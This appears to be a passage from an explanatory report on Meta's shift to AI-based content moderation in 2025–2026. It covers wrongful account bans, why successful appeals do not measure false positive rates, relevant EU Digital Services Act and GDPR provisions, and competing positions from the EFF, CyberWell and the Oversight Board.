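Meta's reports for 2025 describe the prevalence of violating content as mostly unchanged, and hateful conduct is not among the exceptions they list. Bullying and violent content rose slightly on Facebook in early 2025. Outside groups disagree with Meta's account. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025, according to *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta has rejected similar claims about antisemitic posts (The Jerusalem Post, *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*).

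Both sides' figures could be accurate. Meta counts only content that breaks its current rules, so comments that became allowed in January 2025 dropped out of its figures, while a campaign group with a broader definition would still count them. Neither measure isolates the effect of the higher thresholds, because Meta also changed its rules and how it searches for violations at about the same time.

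### More advanced AI and the errors of 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would hand much more of its moderation to advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It promised to deploy each system only after that system consistently outperformed existing methods. In early tests, the new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Other tests covered scams, stolen accounts and celebrity impersonation. Meta gave no result for hate speech, and identifying it depends far more on context than identifying a fake shop's web address does.

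By June, language models were doing about half of the reviews that Meta had once given to people, and the company aimed to automate at least 90% of reviews in some categories of violation by the end of the year. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026), a Fortune article, takes these figures from the Financial Times. Some employees warned that the shift was happening too fast and with too little oversight.

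News outlets have since reported many wrongful bans and restrictions. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, describes the first three cases in this table, and Wallace describes the other two:

| Affected accounts | Ground for the restriction | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| English-teaching business run from Portugal | Fraud and deception | Meta rejected the appeal after a week and ruled out another review |
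| JuneteenthNY, a group in New York | Child exploitation material, after hackers had seized the accounts | Appeals to Meta failed until the New York Times intervened |
| An influencer | Copyright, in the second of two bans | Meta restored the account, banned it again within days and restored it once more |
| Brazilian president Lula's campaign | No content rule; Meta cited technical errors | An electoral court ordered equal treatment of the candidates |
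| No Kings, a US protest coalition | Network security | The Instagram account was offline for about 90 minutes and its managers were locked out for hours |

None of these was a hate speech decision, and they are weak evidence against the new language models, since a Meta spokesman said that older tools had banned all five accounts the New York Times asked about. Meta first attributed the No Kings suspension to unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. A day later, it blamed security software that had reacted to an AI tool reading profiles and posts in bursts. The Oversight Board nevertheless criticised Meta over the Brazilian and No Kings cases (Combs, 2026, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*). The Board also saw recurring failures, according to the Rio Times' *Meta Oversight Board Flags 2 Election Errors* (2026).

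In its filing to the Brazilian court, Meta listed human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. The teachers in Portugal waited a week for a rejection that Constantin describes as automated, although Meta had written in March that people would keep a key role in appeals against disabled accounts. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review of appeals. A user wrongly banned for hate speech would have to use the same appeals process to explain a joke or a quotation.

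### Why successful appeals don't measure the false positive rate

Platforms often publish how many decisions they reversed. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* has separate charts of the hateful conduct posts that users appealed and those that Meta restored. The share of appeals that succeed can be very different from the error rate.

Suppose a platform has a million posts, of which 5,000 are hateful. It removes 2,000 of the hateful ones and 1,000 harmless ones. People whose harmless posts it removed appeal 30% of the time, and the others 5% of the time. Reviewers restore 80% of the harmless posts that reach them and, by mistake, 10% of the hateful ones:

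| | Hateful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Appealed | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Restored | 10 | 240 | 250 |

This platform wrongly removed 1,000 of 995,000 harmless posts, a false positive rate of 0.1%. Those posts made up 33% of all removals. Users won 63% of appeals, and the platform restored 8% of the posts it had removed.

Now suppose that the platform hides the appeal button, and only 10% of the wrongly flagged users find it. Reviewers then restore 90 posts out of 200 appeals. The share of successful appeals falls to 45% and the share of removals restored falls to 3%, although the platform makes the same mistakes. Appeals and restorations at Meta fell in early 2025. Better decisions may have been one cause, but fewer removals would also have reduced both.

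Restorations are an imperfect count of errors for other reasons too. Meta also restores posts when it notices a problem itself or when circumstances change, so some restored posts never went through an appeal, and some removals were not mistakes at the time. People whose hateful posts the system missed have no reason to appeal, so the figures leave out those errors.

Published error rates can be ambiguous. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, cites leaked documents about Meta's software for detecting terrorist content, which wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". This almost certainly means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, because a false positive rate of 77% would mean that Meta had deleted most of the harmless Arabic posts on its platforms. The figure also concerns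 the rules on terrorism, not hate speech.

To measure the false positive rate for hate speech, a platform would need to label a random sample of its hateful conduct removals, estimate how many were wrong, and divide by the number of harmless posts. To measure recall, it would also need to label a random sample of the posts it left online.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) gives users rights against both kinds of error. It covers decisions based on a platform's own rules as well as those based on law, so users have a right to an explanation and an appeal even when their post is legal.

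Article 15 requires yearly reports on moderation, though small companies are mostly exempt. The reports must include indicators of the accuracy of automated tools, their possible rate of error, and the number of complaints and reversals. Under Article 42, the largest platforms must report twice a year and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. These figures could show that a detector works well in German but badly in Maltese. However, the Act doesn't specify how to calculate the rate of error. In the example above, a platform that counted only reversed removals as errors would report a rate of 8%, even though a third of its removals were wrong. Meta's reports under the Act also include account restrictions and the reasons for them.

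Article 17 requires a platform to give the user a statement of reasons when it removes a post, reduces its reach, stops payments or suspends an account. The statement must identify the restriction, the facts and the rule behind it, and whether software detected the post or made the decision. Without it, users may never notice that a post's reach was reduced. But the platform doesn't have to reveal the hate score or the words that raised it, so someone flagged for quoting hate speech to counter it may learn which rule was applied without learning that the quotation triggered the flag.

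Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it online, which makes this one of the few remedies for missed hate speech. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. A rejection by software alone, as in Constantin's account of the Portuguese case, would not meet that standard. It is less clear whether a decision meets it when a moderator simply accepts the software's score.

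Users who are still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator (Article 21). These bodies charge users little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if the user wins. They normally have 90 days to decide, which is a long time for a business that has lost its account. The platform has to cooperate in good faith, but it does not have to follow the decision.

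Article 23 requires platforms to suspend, for a reasonable period and after a warning, users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. Platforms must judge each case individually, considering the number of illegal posts, their share of everything the user posted, their gravity and, where possible, the user's intention. Suspending anyone with more than ten flagged posts takes only the number into account. Considering the share as well would protect harmless users who post a lot, and considering intention would protect those who quote abuse to condemn it. Much of what platforms call hate speech is not manifestly illegal, so Article 23 does not cover it. Platforms can apply their own strike systems to such content, but they still have to give reasons and handle complaints.

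Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing an account that provides someone's income could well qualify, while the removal of one comment probably would not. The right does not apply to decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. If a platform relies on a contract or consent, the user can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

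In the 2023 SCHUFA case on credit ratings, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a person's score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if someone else relies heavily on the score. By analogy, a company that sold user-level hate scores might fall under Article 22 even if its customers did the banning. The article also restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data such as sexual orientation. This is another obstacle to estimating users' identities in order to recognise reclaimed slurs.

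### Three positions on automated moderation

The EFF accepts that automated moderation will continue, and that it spares people from reading and watching disturbing material. York and McSherry want software to help moderators, not replace them. One of their eight recommendations is that human moderators promptly decide every appeal, after users have had a chance to explain the context. They also ask for regular audits for bias, especially in languages with little training data, and oppose laws that in effect force platforms to automate. They endorse the Santa Clara Principles, under which companies should automate removals and suspensions only with "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality of the process.

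Having people review appeals might be too expensive for all of Meta's rules, but it looks affordable for hate speech. Assume that users appeal one removal in ten, that each appeal takes two minutes to review, and that a moderator works 520 hours a quarter. At 490 million removals a quarter across all rules, Meta would need about 3,100 full-time moderators to review appeals. For the 3.4 million hateful conduct removals of early 2025, it would need about 22, or about 220 if users appealed every removal. The real number would be higher, since Meta needs moderators for many languages and hard cases take longer than two minutes, but cost would still be a poor reason to leave these appeals to software.

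CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, is more concerned about missed hate speech. In October 2026 it submitted a comment titled *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* to the Oversight Board. One of its examples is an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with a caption that combines the number six million with a juice box emoji. "Juice" sounds like "Jews", so the caption celebrates the Holocaust without using a hateful word. CyberWell also describes users who add jokes or disclaimers to get past moderation, and inconsistent enforcement against accounts with large followings that repeatedly spread hate. It thinks language models could help Meta review more content and leave the harder cases to people, provided the models can interpret such context.

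The EFF is concerned with wrongful removals and CyberWell with missed hate speech, but both errors depend on how well a system uses context. A model that recognises quotation and irony can leave counterspeech up and still catch coded antisemitism such as the juice box emoji.

The Oversight Board has criticised both wrongful removals and failures to remove hate speech. The Oversight Board (2024) found that automated systems handle context poorly and therefore apply rules incorrectly. In a more recent case, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, Meta had left up a deepfake of a local politician, and the Board decided that Facebook should remove it as hate speech against refugees.

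A few days after Meta's March 2026 announcement, the Board's four co-chairs responded in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They saw potential for fewer false positives, better explanations to users and better moderation in neglected languages. They also warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and that language models can be biased or make things up. They asked Meta to accept independent oversight, regularly audit actual performance, and publish its test results across cultures and conflict zones, but they did not ask it to keep people in charge of every decision.

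The Oversight Board is for the first time reviewing how Meta disables accounts, according to Turner (2026) in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. Until recently, it had dealt only with posts. The review could matter more to users wrongly banned for hate speech than another ruling on a single post, especially if it leads Meta to publish how often it disables accounts by mistake under each of its rules.
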